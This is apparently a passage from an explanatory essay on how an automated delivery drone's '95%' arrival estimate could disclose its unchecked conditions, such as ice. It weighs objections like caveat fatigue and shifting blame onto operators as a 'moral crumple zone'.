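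The committee gives particular priority to helping people recognise when a system is at or near its limits, especially if the system can't detect this itself. It cites an experiment in which adding an AI's reasoning to a display increased correct use of the AI by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty increased correct use by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%. Other studies found that too much information could have a negative effect on some people.

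The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific about documentation. It calls for high-risk systems to come with instructions that cover their accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. But a drone company could list ice as one of those circumstances in its instructions and still show only "95%" on the launch screen.

### Rewriting the drone's "95%"

A better launch screen might read:

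> **The chance of arrival is 95% if there is no ice.** This estimate uses battery charge, distance and payload, and assumes wind below 30 km/h and motors in good condition. **Ice has not been checked.** The estimate does not apply if there is ice, so the wings, propellers and icing forecast need to be checked before launch.

The condition is in the same sentence as the number, so readers see them together. The list of inputs gives the operator a chance to notice something the designers missed, such as a flock of birds. The instruction identifies the main factor left out and where to look for it. The wording is untested, and the wind limit is invented.

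The last sentence doesn't give the operator a number for an icy day. If the company's records show that one in five icy flights arrives, the screen should include that. If the operator knows only that the forecast gives a 20% chance of icing, the software can calculate and add "about 80% overall, given today's forecast".

### Objections to disclosure

People may stop reading a caveat that they see before every launch. The 46-word statement above takes about 12 seconds to read, which adds up to almost 40 minutes for someone who launches 200 drones a day. The reminders in the house-price experiment are some evidence for repeating a short message, but each participant saw them only 24 times, while an operator might see this caveat thousands of times.

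The company could display only the first line and the ice check, and put the rest behind a button. It could also show the ice check only when the temperature is below 5 °C, which would make it more noticeable. But operators might then assume that no message means no ice, and a faulty thermometer could keep the message from appearing on a freezing day.

Naming ice could also make people think it is the only thing missing. In the car-diagram experiment, people greatly underestimated the causes grouped under "all other problems", and they might also underestimate causes that a list of omissions doesn't name. Showing counts could help people take those causes into account. If 50 flights failed last winter, 35 because of ice and 15 because of something else the software ignores, the screen could include both counts, though past counts can't include a danger that hasn't yet caused a failure.

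The most serious objection is that disclosure can shift blame. Once a warning to check for ice appears on the screen, the company can blame the operator for a crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. An operator who launches 200 drones a day from a distant office and can't see the wings would be in that position.

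Hiding the omission wouldn't protect the operator, who would still have launched the drone and would have had less chance of preventing the crash. It would be fairer to require the check only of someone who can see the aircraft and has the time to check it and the authority to cancel the flight. If there is no such person, the company should ground the drone in freezing weather or fit an ice sensor. The warning also shows that the company knew about the problem, which makes it harder to justify doing neither.
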